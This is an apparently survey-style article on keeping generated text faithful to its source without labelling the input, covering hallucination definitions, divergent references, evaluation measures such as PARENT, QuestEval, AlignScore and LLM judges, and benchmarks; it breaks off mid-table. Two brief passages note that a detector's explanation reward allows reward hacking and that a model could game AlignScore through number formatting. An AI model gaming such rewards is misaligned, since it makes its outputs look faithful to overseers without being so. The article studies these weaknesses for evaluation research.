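# Keeping generated text faithful to its source without labelling the input

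## What faithfulness to a source means, and what labelling the input involves

Conditional text generation is the task of writing text that conveys a given input, called the source. The source may be a table, a news article, or a passage that a search system retrieved. Data-to-text generation starts from structured data such as a table or a set of facts, and summarization starts from a longer document. In both tasks the source already contains the information the text should convey, whereas a story generator has to invent its content. For this reason, Li, Wu and colleagues call summarization, translation and data-to-text generation "non-open-ended" in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022).

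Language models write fluently, but they often add details that aren't in the source, or change or omit details that are. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats this as a problem common to translation, summarization and data-to-text generation, in which the text is plausible but too weakly grounded in the input. One remedy is to label the source so that a program can tell which part of it each phrase should express. People have to make those labels afresh for each new kind of source, so researchers have looked for methods that don't need them. Any such method still needs some signal that separates faithful text from unfaithful text, which raises the questions of where that signal comes from and whether it is good enough to keep a model to its source.

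### Faithful, factual and complete text

Suppose a patient record has five fields: age 45, sex male, symptom persistent cough, diagnosis pneumonia, and treatment antibiotics. The first three outputs below are reworded from an example given for this record in *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth is an extra case.

| Output | Faithful | Factual | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
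| A 45-year-old man with a cough due to pneumonia receives antibiotics. | Yes | Yes | Almost none ("persistent" is missing) |
| A 45-year-old man with a cough due to pneumonia receives amoxicillin. | No | Plausibly | The record names no drug |
| A 21-year-old woman with a headache due to migraine receives antibiotics. | No | No | Age, sex, symptom and diagnosis contradict the record |
| A 45-year-old man has pneumonia. | Yes | Yes | Symptom and treatment are missing |

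Text is faithful if the source supports everything it says, even if the source is wrong. If a clerk had typed 45 as the age of a man of 54, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake. Text is factual if it is true of the world, and it may include facts missing from the source. Duong and colleagues mark the amoxicillin sentence as factual because doctors commonly prescribe that drug for pneumonia. That is generous, since this man may have received something else. From the record alone, a checker can tell whether the sentence is faithful, but not whether it is factual.

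*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition that most later work follows. A summary contains a hallucination if the source document does not support some span of its words. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are not hallucinations. A single unsupported word makes the whole summary unfaithful.

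An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, like the 21-year-old woman above. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like the amoxicillin. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define the terms this way in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, and Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) still do in *Text Generation*, a review of the literature up to December 2025. Maynez and colleagues had defined them slightly differently, by where the material came from. Under their definition, intrinsic errors misuse words and concepts from the document, and extrinsic errors bring in new ones. The two tests usually give the same result, but they can differ on a phrase such as "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith", which one system wrote about an article on Goldsmith's selection as a candidate. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase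 as intrinsic because its parts come from the article, although they object only that the article does not confirm it.

Some recent work uses the term "faithfulness hallucination". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) applies it to any output that departs from the input or the user's instruction, which is broader than departing from the source alone.

None of these definitions covers omissions, the last row of the table. An omission is source content that the text should have conveyed but did not. A very short text can still be faithful, and an empty one always is, because it has no span that could lack support. How much the text should convey depends on the task. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, point out that in some datasets the text should cover every record in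 the source, and in others only the important ones. When the aim is full coverage, a single question can test for both additions and omissions. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, asked their raters whether a text contained "all and only the information from the data".

Researchers disagree about whether a summary or other generated text may add true information that is not in its source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve a summary, and compare this to a sports reporter drawing on knowledge of the game. Dhingra and colleagues told their raters to count any additional information against a text, even if it was true and valuable. The choice would matter less if most additions were true, but the evidence on that is mixed. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and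 web searches, and more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (information not in the source) were wrong. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that more than half of hallucinated entities, such as names and places, were factual, citing among others *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). The two results conflict less than they appear to, because that study judged single entities in summaries from BART, a pretrained model, while Maynez and colleagues judged whole sentences, mostly from models without pretraining. Either way, the reader of a patient summary cannot tell which details came from the record, so Dhingra and colleagues' stricter rule seems right for that use.

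### Why training on references teaches models to add content

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a source *x* and a reference *y*, a text that a person wrote or that a program collected from the web. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x),$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th word of the reference. The loss falls whenever the model makes the next reference word more probable. It treats a word that comes from the source exactly like a word that comes from the writer's own knowledge.

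WikiBio shows the consequence. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced the dataset, which contains 728,321 biographies from the English Wikipedia. The source is the infobox, the table of facts beside an article, and the reference is the article's first sentence. Dhingra and colleagues work through the entry for Michael Dahlquist. His infobox gives his dates, birthplace (Seattle), place of death, occupation (drummer) and instrument (drums). The reference adds that he drummed "in the Seattle band Silkworm". No model could get "Silkworm" from that table. But from many such pairs, a model can learn that a band tends to follow the words "was a drummer in the", and it will then supply a band for the next drummer whose infobox lists none. The reference also leaves out Dahlquist's birthplace, so training on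 it encourages the model to omit facts from the source.

Dhingra and colleagues call such references divergent. They showed each table and its reference to three workers and took the majority view. By that measure, 62% of the references contained extra information, and the table entailed the other 38%. (A text entails a statement if a reader of the text would infer that the statement is true.) The 62% is a rough figure because the workers differed over what one may reasonably infer from a table. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gardent and colleagues applied a stricter test to 50 random WikiBio pairs, checking whether each reference had nothing added and nothing missing, and none passed.

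In news summarization the divergence is larger still. XSum, which *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) introduced, contains 226,711 BBC articles. The reference is each article's introductory sentence and the source is the rest of the article, so any fact that the journalist gave only in that sentence is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine 500 of the references and found 23.1% of them faithful. This is the origin of the common statement that articles entail only about 20% of XSum's references, which Roit, Ferret and colleagues repeat in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). Their own raters, on a sample of 100, arrived at 23.6%. Yet when they ran an automatic entailment classifier over the training pairs, it passed 60% of them, so estimates of how many references are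 faithful depend heavily on who or what judges them.

The models that Maynez and colleagues trained on XSum also added information that was not in the source. Between 63% and 72% of their summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, compared with 73% of the journalists' references. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but the models' were mostly false, because the models had learned to add background without the knowledge to get it right. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries but in only 7% of the references, so imitation explains them much less well. Maynez and colleagues attributed them to the models' weak grasp of the document.

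Cleaner references should help with the additions, and two datasets provide them. WebNLG, from Gardent and colleagues, pairs sets of one to seven facts from the knowledge base DBpedia with texts that crowdworkers wrote to express exactly those facts. ToTTo, from Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), has more than 120,000 training examples, each with a Wikipedia table, a few highlighted cells and a sentence that annotators cut down until the table supported all of it. Annotators deleted something from 85% of the sentences, and the average length fell from 26.6 tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 15.9. Even so, the models that Parikh and colleagues trained on these references often produced phrases with no support in the table, so removing divergent references, a major cause of unfaithful text, does not eliminate the problem.

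### Labels on the input

The highlighted cells in ToTTo are an input-side annotation, which is a label that someone adds to the source or to the link between its parts and the text. Older systems for dialogue and data-to-text generation relied on such labels. Ji and colleagues give an example from a hotel-booking system, where the source is `inform(name = pickwick hotel, pricerange = moderate)`. Here "inform" is a dialogue act, a label for what the utterance should do, and "name" and "pricerange" are slots, labelled places that each hold one value. These labels make errors easy to identify. A sentence that puts the hotel in a high price range gives a slot the wrong value, and a sentence that places it in San Diego adds a slot that the source lacks.

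An alignment labels the link between input and text by recording which cell or slot, if any, each word expresses. For example, it links "drummer" to Dahlquist's occupation but leaves "Silkworm" unlinked. Lebret and colleagues describe earlier systems that first aligned records with sentences and then learned which records to mention, and others that needed explicitly aligned pairs as training data. Matching strings is not enough to produce these links. Gardent and colleagues quote an example from a corpus about televisions, where the slot `hasusbport=true` becomes "USB-enabled" in the text.

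Column headings and field names differ from annotations because they come with the table, and nobody adds them to train a generator. A method that uses the word "Occupation" in an infobox uses structure the source already has, but a method that needs to know which words in a sentence express the occupation needs an annotation or some way to estimate one.

Labelling takes less work when the data comes before the text. According to Gardent and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2016) first enumerated combinations of dialogue acts and slots for televisions, laptops, restaurants and hotels, and crowdworkers then wrote a sentence for each. The labels took almost no extra work because they existed before the text did. However, Parikh and colleagues say that sentences annotators write from scratch often lack variety. When the text already exists, annotators have to read it and connect it to the data.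 For ToTTo, they checked that each table was readable, highlighted the supporting cells, deleted unsupported phrases and replaced pronouns with names. A second group then corrected the grammar. About 30% of the examples dropped out because the table supported no part of the sentence. Deeper linguistic labels take still more work because, as Gardent and colleagues note, annotating text with parse trees or graphs of its meaning requires experts rather than crowdworkers.

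The labels are also hard to reuse. A price-range slot doesn't help with a hospital record, and a system trained on one set of slots learns the vocabulary of that set. Some of the domain corpora that Gardent and colleagues list are tiny. The football commentary corpus has 1,539 pairs and 214 distinct words, and the biology corpus has 284 pairs. The weather corpus has 29,528 pairs but only 345 distinct words, while WikiBio has more than 400,000. Tools that rely on a fixed schema have the same limit. Dhingra and colleagues could not reuse a model that extracts facts from basketball reports, because it required every table to have the same attributes and names in the text to match the table exactly. They trained a new one for WikiBio, and it recovered the tables with an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 35.1%.

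### Other sources of supervision

A developer without labelled inputs has to find the training signal elsewhere. The main options differ in who or what judges whether a text is faithful.

| Supervision | What supplies the signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of outputs | People mark errors in generated texts or choose the better of two | Expensive, and specific to the task |
| Structure already in the source | Field names and values, which a program compares with the text | Prose has no fields, and paraphrases escape simple matching |
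| Labels borrowed from another task | A classifier trained on existing data, such as sentence pairs with entailment labels | The new texts may differ from the ones it learned on |
| Source-reference pairs alone | The references themselves, as examples of good text | References diverge from their sources |
| A model's own judgement | A language model's verdict on a text, or its word probabilities | The model's errors and biases enter the training |

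Collecting human judgements of outputs does not require labelling the source, but it is still costly. Roit and colleagues point out that developers have to collect new judgements for each task, and Duong and colleagues doubt that judgements from one domain carry over to another.

Borrowed labels are also human labels, but they were made for a different task. In natural language inference (NLI), the task behind most entailment classifiers, annotators decide whether one text follows from another, and datasets of these decisions already exist. Roit and colleagues chose an NLI classifier as their training signal partly because the same notion of support applies to many generation tasks. A developer who uses such a classifier doesn't label anything, but the method still depends on a large amount of earlier annotation.

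Language models can now replace human annotators. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess another model's output. Becker and colleagues class its assessments as model-generated annotations rather than human labels. They report that LLM judges agree closely with human preferences in some settings, but tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and, at times, their own output.

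Source-reference pairs require the least extra work, since any supervised system already has them. Duong and colleagues describe their method as self-supervised because it needs no labels beyond these pairs. It trains the model to prefer each reference to a corrupted text. On WikiBio or XSum, however, most of the preferred texts would contain something that the source does not support.

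## How unfaithful text is measured, and what each measure needs

References that diverge from their sources distort evaluation as well as training, because the traditional automatic measures score a text by how closely it resembles a reference. BLEU is based on the share of the generated text's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. ROUGE is based on the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the generated text. Neither uses the source, so if a reference contains an unsupported detail, a text that reproduces it scores higher than one that leaves it out.

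Even a partial match helps. Dhingra and colleagues made up three sentences about Michael Dahlquist, a drummer whose reference mentions "the Seattle band Silkworm". Each begins with his name, his dates and "was a drummer", then continues as follows.

| Continuation | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (nothing further) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
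| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Only the first sentence is false, but it has the highest BLEU score because it shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. The third has the lowest ROUGE score, although the infobox supports all of it and it contains the most correct information.

### PARENT

The last column is PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table), which Dhingra and colleagues designed for divergent references. It compares a text with both the source table and the reference, using *w(g)*, an estimate of the probability that the source table supports an n-gram *g*. The simpler of two versions of *w(g)* is the fraction of words in *g* that occur anywhere in the source table, including field names. The other estimates the probability from how often table words and reference words occur together in the training data.

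Entailed precision measures how much of the generated text *G* is correct. For n-grams of length *n* it is

$$E_p^n=\frac{\sum_{g\in G_n}\big[\Pr(g\in R)+\Pr(g\notin R)\,w(g)\big]\,\#_G(g)}{\sum_{g\in G_n}\#_G(g)},$$

where $\#_G(g)$ is the number of times *g* occurs in the text. An n-gram earns full credit if it is in the reference *R*, and otherwise earns *w(g)*.

Recall against the reference measures how much of the reference the text reproduces, and gives little weight to whatever the table doesn't support:

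$$E_r^n(R)=\frac{\sum_{g\in R_n}\#_{G,R}(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g\in R_n}\#_R(g)\,w(g)}.$$

Here $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the counts of *g* in the two texts. PARENT takes the geometric mean of each quantity over *n* = 1 to 4, which gives $E_p$ and $E_r(R)$.

Coverage of the table measures how many of its *K* records appear in the text:

$$E_r(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\bar r_k,G)}{|\bar r_k|},$$

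where $\bar r_k$ is the value in record *k*, and LCS is the largest number of its words that appear in the text in the same order. The two kinds of recall and the precision then combine as

$$E_r=E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda},\qquad \mathrm{PARENT}=\frac{2E_pE_r}{E_p+E_r}.$$

The weight λ sets how much coverage counts. Developers can tune it on human ratings or, if they have none, set 1 − λ to the reference's own coverage of the table, so that a reference that omits a lot counts for less.

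Suppose a table gives a name (Ann Lee), an occupation (drummer) and a birthplace (Leeds). The reference is "Ann Lee is a drummer with Foxglove", which names a band that isn't in the table. One model writes "Ann Lee is a drummer from Leeds" and another writes "Ann Lee is a drummer from York". Both sentences share the same five words with the reference, so BLEU and ROUGE give them the same score.

PARENT can, using the simpler version of *w(g)*. In the Leeds sentence, five of the seven words are in the reference, "Leeds" is in the table and "from" is in neither, so the single-word precision is 6/7. For sequences of two, three and four words, it is 5/6, 4/5 and 11/16. The York sentence gets 5/7, 3/4, 11/15 and 5/8. Recall against the reference is the same for both (1, 4/5, 2/3 and 2/3), but the Leeds sentence covers all three records and the York sentence covers two. The reference also covers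 two of the three, so 1 − λ is 2/3. The last column scores a third text, an exact copy of the reference.

| | "from Leeds" | "from York" | Copy of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Entailed precision | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Recall against the reference | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Coverage of the table | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Combined recall | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| PARENT | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

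The copy scores higher than the faithful sentence even though it contains the unsupported band. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is unlikely to produce the same extra words as the reference. That is reasonable for a rare name like Silkworm, but less so for stock phrases that recur across many references. The concern grows when developers use PARENT as a training reward. Simple word overlap also ignores which field a word came from, so a sentence saying Dahlquist was born in Skokie, where he actually died, would get full credit for "Skokie".

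To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues showed crowdworkers 1,100 WikiBio tables with pairs of texts and asked which text was the better summary. They turned the 8,800 choices into a quality score for each model and correlated those scores with each automatic measure.

| Measure | Four different types of model | 13 settings of one model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
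| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PARENT (word overlap) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

A developer who chose settings by ROUGE would therefore tend to pick the worse ones. PARENT does better because it uses the table. Without *w(g)* its average correlation falls to 0.17, and without coverage to 0.33. On WebNLG, where crowdworkers wrote the references from the data, PARENT's advantage nearly disappears (0.85 for the better version of PARENT and 0.82 for BLEU).

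These correlations describe whole models. On a single pair of texts, PARENT matched the worker's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement is noise, because only one worker judged each pair. The workers weighed naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness, so a high correlation with their choices doesn't mean PARENT measures faithfulness in particular.

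### Checking entailment in both directions

A measure can do without references if it checks the text directly against the data. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, do this with an off-the-shelf NLI classifier. Since the classifier reads only sentences, they first turn each fact into one with a template, such as "*X* is located in the *Y*". The classifier then checks whether the generated text entails each fact, and a failure means an omission. A final check runs the other way, from all the facts together to the text, and a failure there means an addition. The overall score is the lowest entailment probability in any of these checks:

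$$s=\min\Big\{\min_i P(\text{text}\Rightarrow f_i),\; P(f_1,\dots,f_k\Rightarrow \text{text})\Big\}.$$

In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area. The text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text entails the location with probability 0.97 but the pub with only 0.04, so the pub counts as an omission. The facts entail the text with probability 0.11, because they don't mention children. The score is 0.04, the lowest of the three probabilities.

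Taking the minimum means that one bad fact is enough to mark the whole text as unfaithful, which fits the strict definition of faithfulness. The omission check makes sense only when the text should convey every fact. When the writer selects from the data, Dušek and Kasner suggest running only the check for additions, or first identifying the selected facts.

The results depended on the texts and the templates. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the measure agreed with a hand-written checking script on 93.3% of outputs when it used eight hand-written templates, and on 87.4% when it used one universal template ("The *predicate* of *subject* is *object*"). It matched expert labels on 97.8% of one system's outputs but only 70% of human-written descriptions, which vary more in wording. For example, it rejected "cheap" as a rendering of "less than £20". On WebNLG, its correlation with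 human ratings was about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, another reference-based measure.

Some of the disagreement came from the human ratings. When Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 WebNLG cases where the measure and the crowdworkers disagreed, they sided with the measure in 42. The workers tended to mark down accurate texts for bad grammar.

### From facts to articles

Ordinary NLI classifiers handle news articles poorly because their training data consists of short sentence pairs. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on NLI data and another on fact-checking data, then tested both on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, each paired with its full article. Both scored about 52% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent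 sentences. Guessing would score 50%.

Their alternative, FactCC, learns from errors that a program makes. The program paraphrases a sentence from an article by translating it into another language and back, which gives a consistent example. It makes inconsistent examples by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". This produced about a million training pairs from unlabelled news articles, and the classifier scored 74%. Kryściński and colleagues still used a further 931 hand-labelled sentences to choose the best version of the model. FactCC is also limited by its rules, and most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce with a rule.

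Another approach extracts facts from the generated text by turning them into questions, then checks whether the source gives the same answers. Kryściński and colleagues quote an article in which a publicist, Angela Moore, reports that the singer B.B. King is back home resting. A summarization model turned this into "Angela Moore was back home resting". From that sentence, a question generator might produce "Who was back home resting?", with the answer "Angela Moore". A question-answering model that reads the article should answer "King", and the difference between the two answers reveals the error.

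Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, run this process in both directions. For precision, they generate questions from the summary *S* and compare its answers with those from the document *D*:

$$\mathrm{Prec}=\frac{1}{|Q(S)|}\sum_{(q,r)\in Q(S)}F_1\big(A(D,q),\,r\big),$$

where *r* is the summary's answer to question *q*, $A(D,q)$ is the document's, and $F_1$ measures the words they share. For recall, they generate questions from the document and estimate the probability that the summary answers each one, with more weight on important questions. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. No reference is necessary for scoring, although the version with learned weights uses human summaries to learn which questions matter.

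QuestEval's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with expert ratings of the consistency of news summaries, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE with one reference and 0.18 with eleven. QuestEval's precision score alone reached 0.47. Adding recall raised the correlation with ratings of relevance from 0.22 to 0.39 but slightly lowered the correlation with consistency. A developer measuring faithfulness should therefore look at precision separately, since the combined score can fall when a faithful summary omits something.

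Counting shared words fails on answers such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", which have none in common. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), a measure for dialogue systems that answer from a passage, instead compares the two answers with an NLI classifier. An entailed answer scores 1, and a contradicted or missing one scores 0. If the classifier finds neither entailment nor contradiction, the score depends on the words they share. On hand-labelled responses from two systems, Q² separated consistent from inconsistent ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for word matching and 65.3% for applying the NLI classifier directly to the passage and response.

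AlignScore, from 2023, returns to a single classifier but trains it on much more data. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe it, the training set has 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and fact verification. To score a long document, AlignScore divides it into chunks $c_i$ of about 350 tokens and the generated text into *m* sentences $s_j$. It scores each sentence against its best-matching chunk and takes the average:

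$$\mathrm{AlignScore}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i a(c_i,s_j),$$

where *a* is the classifier's probability that the chunk supports the sentence. Long sources no longer cause trouble, but a sentence that combines facts from two distant chunks may find full support in neither. The average is also more lenient than Dušek and Kasner's minimum, because one invented sentence among ten can lower the score by at most 0.1.

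Wang and colleagues got better results from borrowed labels with about a tenth as much data, after removing noisy examples and adding examples with altered names and numbers. The probability of ranking a consistent text above an inconsistent one rose from 79.6% to 83.1%, averaged over four groups of tests.

### Detectors trained on text that models wrote

Language models can produce more varied errors than FactCC's rules, and several recent detectors train on those errors. MiniCheck (2024) uses models to write documents that support or fail to support a given claim. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) goes further with STEMF, a method in which a model improves by generating its own training data.

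Each round of STEMF starts with a thousand how-to articles. The model writes a faithful summary of each, then rewrites the article so that every sentence contradicts the original, and summarizes the rewritten version. Sentences from the second summary serve as unfaithful statements about the original article. The model then judges every summary sentence and explains its verdict. If the verdict doesn't match the expected label, the model gets up to two more attempts. Fine-tuning uses only the judgments that match, and the fine-tuned model starts the next round.

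The labels come entirely from how the model made the sentences. Nobody checks that the "faithful" summaries are faithful, and the filter discards difficult cases that the model keeps getting wrong. Even so, average balanced accuracy over eight tests in seven languages rose from 65.1% to 77.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 75.6% to 78.5% for one with 9 billion. MiniCheck scored 76.1%, and a model with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0% without this training. Training on English alone gave the best average across languages.

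Alfano and colleagues also replaced half of the synthetic examples with human-labelled ones, and the gain fell from 10 points to 8. This is limited evidence against human labels, because the subject matter and the quality of the language changed too. The human-labelled examples were summaries of English news, which the researchers had machine-translated into most of the other languages.

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector that explains its verdicts. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first wrote reasoning, explanations and verdicts for existing pairs of documents and claims. Si and colleagues kept an example only if the larger model's verdict matched the dataset's label, the explanation made the correct label more probable to the model they were about to train, and the example helped with a varied set of other cases. They fine-tuned the detector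 on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, the right format and explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict. An explanation that merely states the verdict might also earn that last reward, which leaves some room for reward hacking.

FaithLens had a macro-F1 of 86.4 over 12 tests. Macro-F1 averages the F-scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the rarer kind counts as much as the more common kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, MiniCheck 80.7, GPT-4o 76.1 and AlignScore 75.6. FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. However, checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

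Si and colleagues' description of the training as "without human efforts" is true only of what they added themselves. Part of their data comes from ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote and labelled, and their first filter uses the labels in the existing datasets. Of the two detectors, STEMF comes closer to needing no human labels.

The measures differ in what they require when someone uses them and in the human work behind them.

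| Measure | Needs a reference? | Form of the source | Human work behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Yes | Not used | The references |
| PARENT | Yes | Table | The references |
| Dušek and Kasner's measure | No | Separate facts, with templates | NLI labels |
| QuestEval | No | Text | Questions and answers, and summaries for the learned weights |
| Q² | No | Text | Questions and answers, NLI labels |
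| FactCC | No | Text | Labels for choosing the best version |
| AlignScore | No | Text | Labels from seven tasks |
| STEMF | No | Text | No faithfulness labels in its basic form |
| FaithLens | No | Text | NLI labels |

None of the measures in the table requires anyone to label the source. Dušek and Kasner's comes closest because it uses templates that a developer has to write, but only once per relation rather than once per example.

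### How far the measures can be trusted

Every accuracy figure above depends on a labelled test set, and people often disagree about faithfulness. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels from crowdworkers but found them too inconsistent to use. They cite earlier work in which agreement reached a kappa of 0.75 only after 12 people had judged each example. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their tests because an earlier study had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled. A difference of a point or two between detectors may therefore reflect problems with the labels rather than a real difference in accuracy.

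Small changes to a text can also make a measure score it wrongly. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a passage about Napoleon's marriage to the Archduchess Marie Louise, and a claim that misspelled her name as "Mari Louze" still scored 0.97. For another passage, a claim that a mountain range reaches "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but removing the comma cut the score to 0.02. A model trained to score well on such a measure could raise its score by changing how it writes numbers, yet receive no penalty for getting names wrong.

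Detectors are much less accurate on hard cases than on average. *FaithBench* (2025) collected summaries from ten language models and had experts label them. Most detectors were correct about 50% of the time. The benchmark includes only summaries on which popular detectors, among them GPT-4o as a judge, had disagreed, so this figure does not describe accuracy in everyday use.

Large language models are now commonly used to judge faithfulness, and their results are uneven too. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), has 1,719 examples in which a model must answer a request using only the document provided. Other language models then judge whether the document supports the response. The best model on the first leaderboard, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

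A later version kept the same prompts but replaced the judges. To choose the new ones, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested candidates on 320 private examples, about 80% of them in one class. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro-F1 of 65.3 and GPT-5 had 65.2. Ranking the candidates by accuracy would have been misleading, because a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have been right about 80% of the time without identifying any examples of the rarer class. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than GPT-5 (76.9% against 71.6%), but its F-score on the rarer class was only 15.9, compared with GPT-5's 50.3.

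The gap between 65 on this test and GPT-5.2's 86 on Si and colleagues' tests probably comes more from the examples than from the models. A judge's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another, so a developer should check the judge against some human labels from the intended task.

Public rankings carry the same uncertainty. Since 2023, the company Vectara has used its own detector, HHEM, to rank language models by how often they hallucinate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues began a second project alongside that ranking because of limitations in current detectors, as they explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Headline scores can also combine different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro led the overall FACTS ranking with 68.8, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, but that score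 covers image understanding, memory and web search as well as answers from a document.

### Testing with altered passages

A benchmark can avoid the need for a judge by altering the source so that the faithful answer is known in advance. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, built about 4,900 such questions, each with a passage of several paragraphs. They are of three kinds:

- In 2,400 unanswerable cases, a language model removed the evidence for the answer. One passage gives figures for Dallas commuters in 2015, but the question is about 2009. The correct response is "unknown".
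- In 1,500 inconsistent cases, the documents support different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The correct response is "conflict".
- In 1,000 counterfactual cases, the passage argues for something false, such as that wood is magnetic. The correct response is the false answer.

The counterfactual cases separate faithfulness from factuality most clearly, because a model that answers from its general knowledge gets them wrong. The instructions tell the model to use only the passage, so correcting the passage counts as an error. Scoring is a simple text match for the expected answer. Crowdworkers checked the first two kinds of question. For the counterfactual ones, Ming and colleagues used a program that searched the passage for the answer's words, after a pilot study showed near-perfect agreement between the program and people.

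The test covered 18 chat models released by September 2024. Their accuracy was between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower when the answer was missing than on the original passages. The largest drop was in Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but recognised only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. Evidently, a model could be good at finding answers and still fail to notice when one was missing. According to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025), models often reverted to common knowledge on the counterfactual passages. These models are now more than two years old, so the figures show that the weakness existed but not how common it is today.

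A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests each question with two passages, one with the key information and one without. A faithful model has to answer when the information is present and abstain when it is missing. If the model gives the correct answer even when the information is missing, it has probably drawn on what it learned in training, but an ordinary accuracy test would count that answer as a success.

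A model can reach a correct answer through unsupported steps, so *GRACE* (2026) applies the test to every step of the model's written reasoning. A step passes if every claim in it is directly supported by the passage or follows logically from it.

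## Methods that depend on labels: slots, alignments and noise marks

Measures can detect unfaithful text, but to prevent it, a developer has to show the model during training which content the source supports. Four methods published between 2018 and 2021 do this with labels, ranging from slots that people wrote into the input to marks that a program computes for each word of the reference. All four used small recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

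### Counting missing and added slots

Many dialogue systems take labelled inputs called dialogue acts, which make errors easy to count. *Slot-consistent NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Iterative Rectification Network* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2020) bases a training reward on that count. Ji and colleagues cite it as an example of a reward designed to reduce hallucination.

Their generator writes a template with a placeholder for each slot, such as "NAME is a nice hotel", and a program fills in the values afterwards. Checking a template therefore only requires comparing two sets. If $g(x)$ is the set of slots in the dialogue act and $g(y)$ is the set of placeholders in the template, the reward is

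$$r_{\text{slot}}=-\,|g(x)\,\triangle\,g(y)|,$$

where △ picks out the slots that are in one set but not the other. (Li and colleagues write the difference as $g(y)-g(x)$, which strictly would ignore missing slots. But they also state that the reward is zero when the sets are equal and negative otherwise, so it has to count both kinds of error.) The matching evaluation measure is the slot error rate, $(p+q)/N$, for *p* missing slots, *q* added slots and *N* slots in the dialogue act.

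One of their examples is a television recommendation with four slots: a name (Crios 93), a family (L1), an audio system (NICAM stereo) and a size (large). An earlier model wrote the first template below, and their system revised it three times. The second revision changed only the wording.

| Template | Missing | Added | Reward | Slot error rate |
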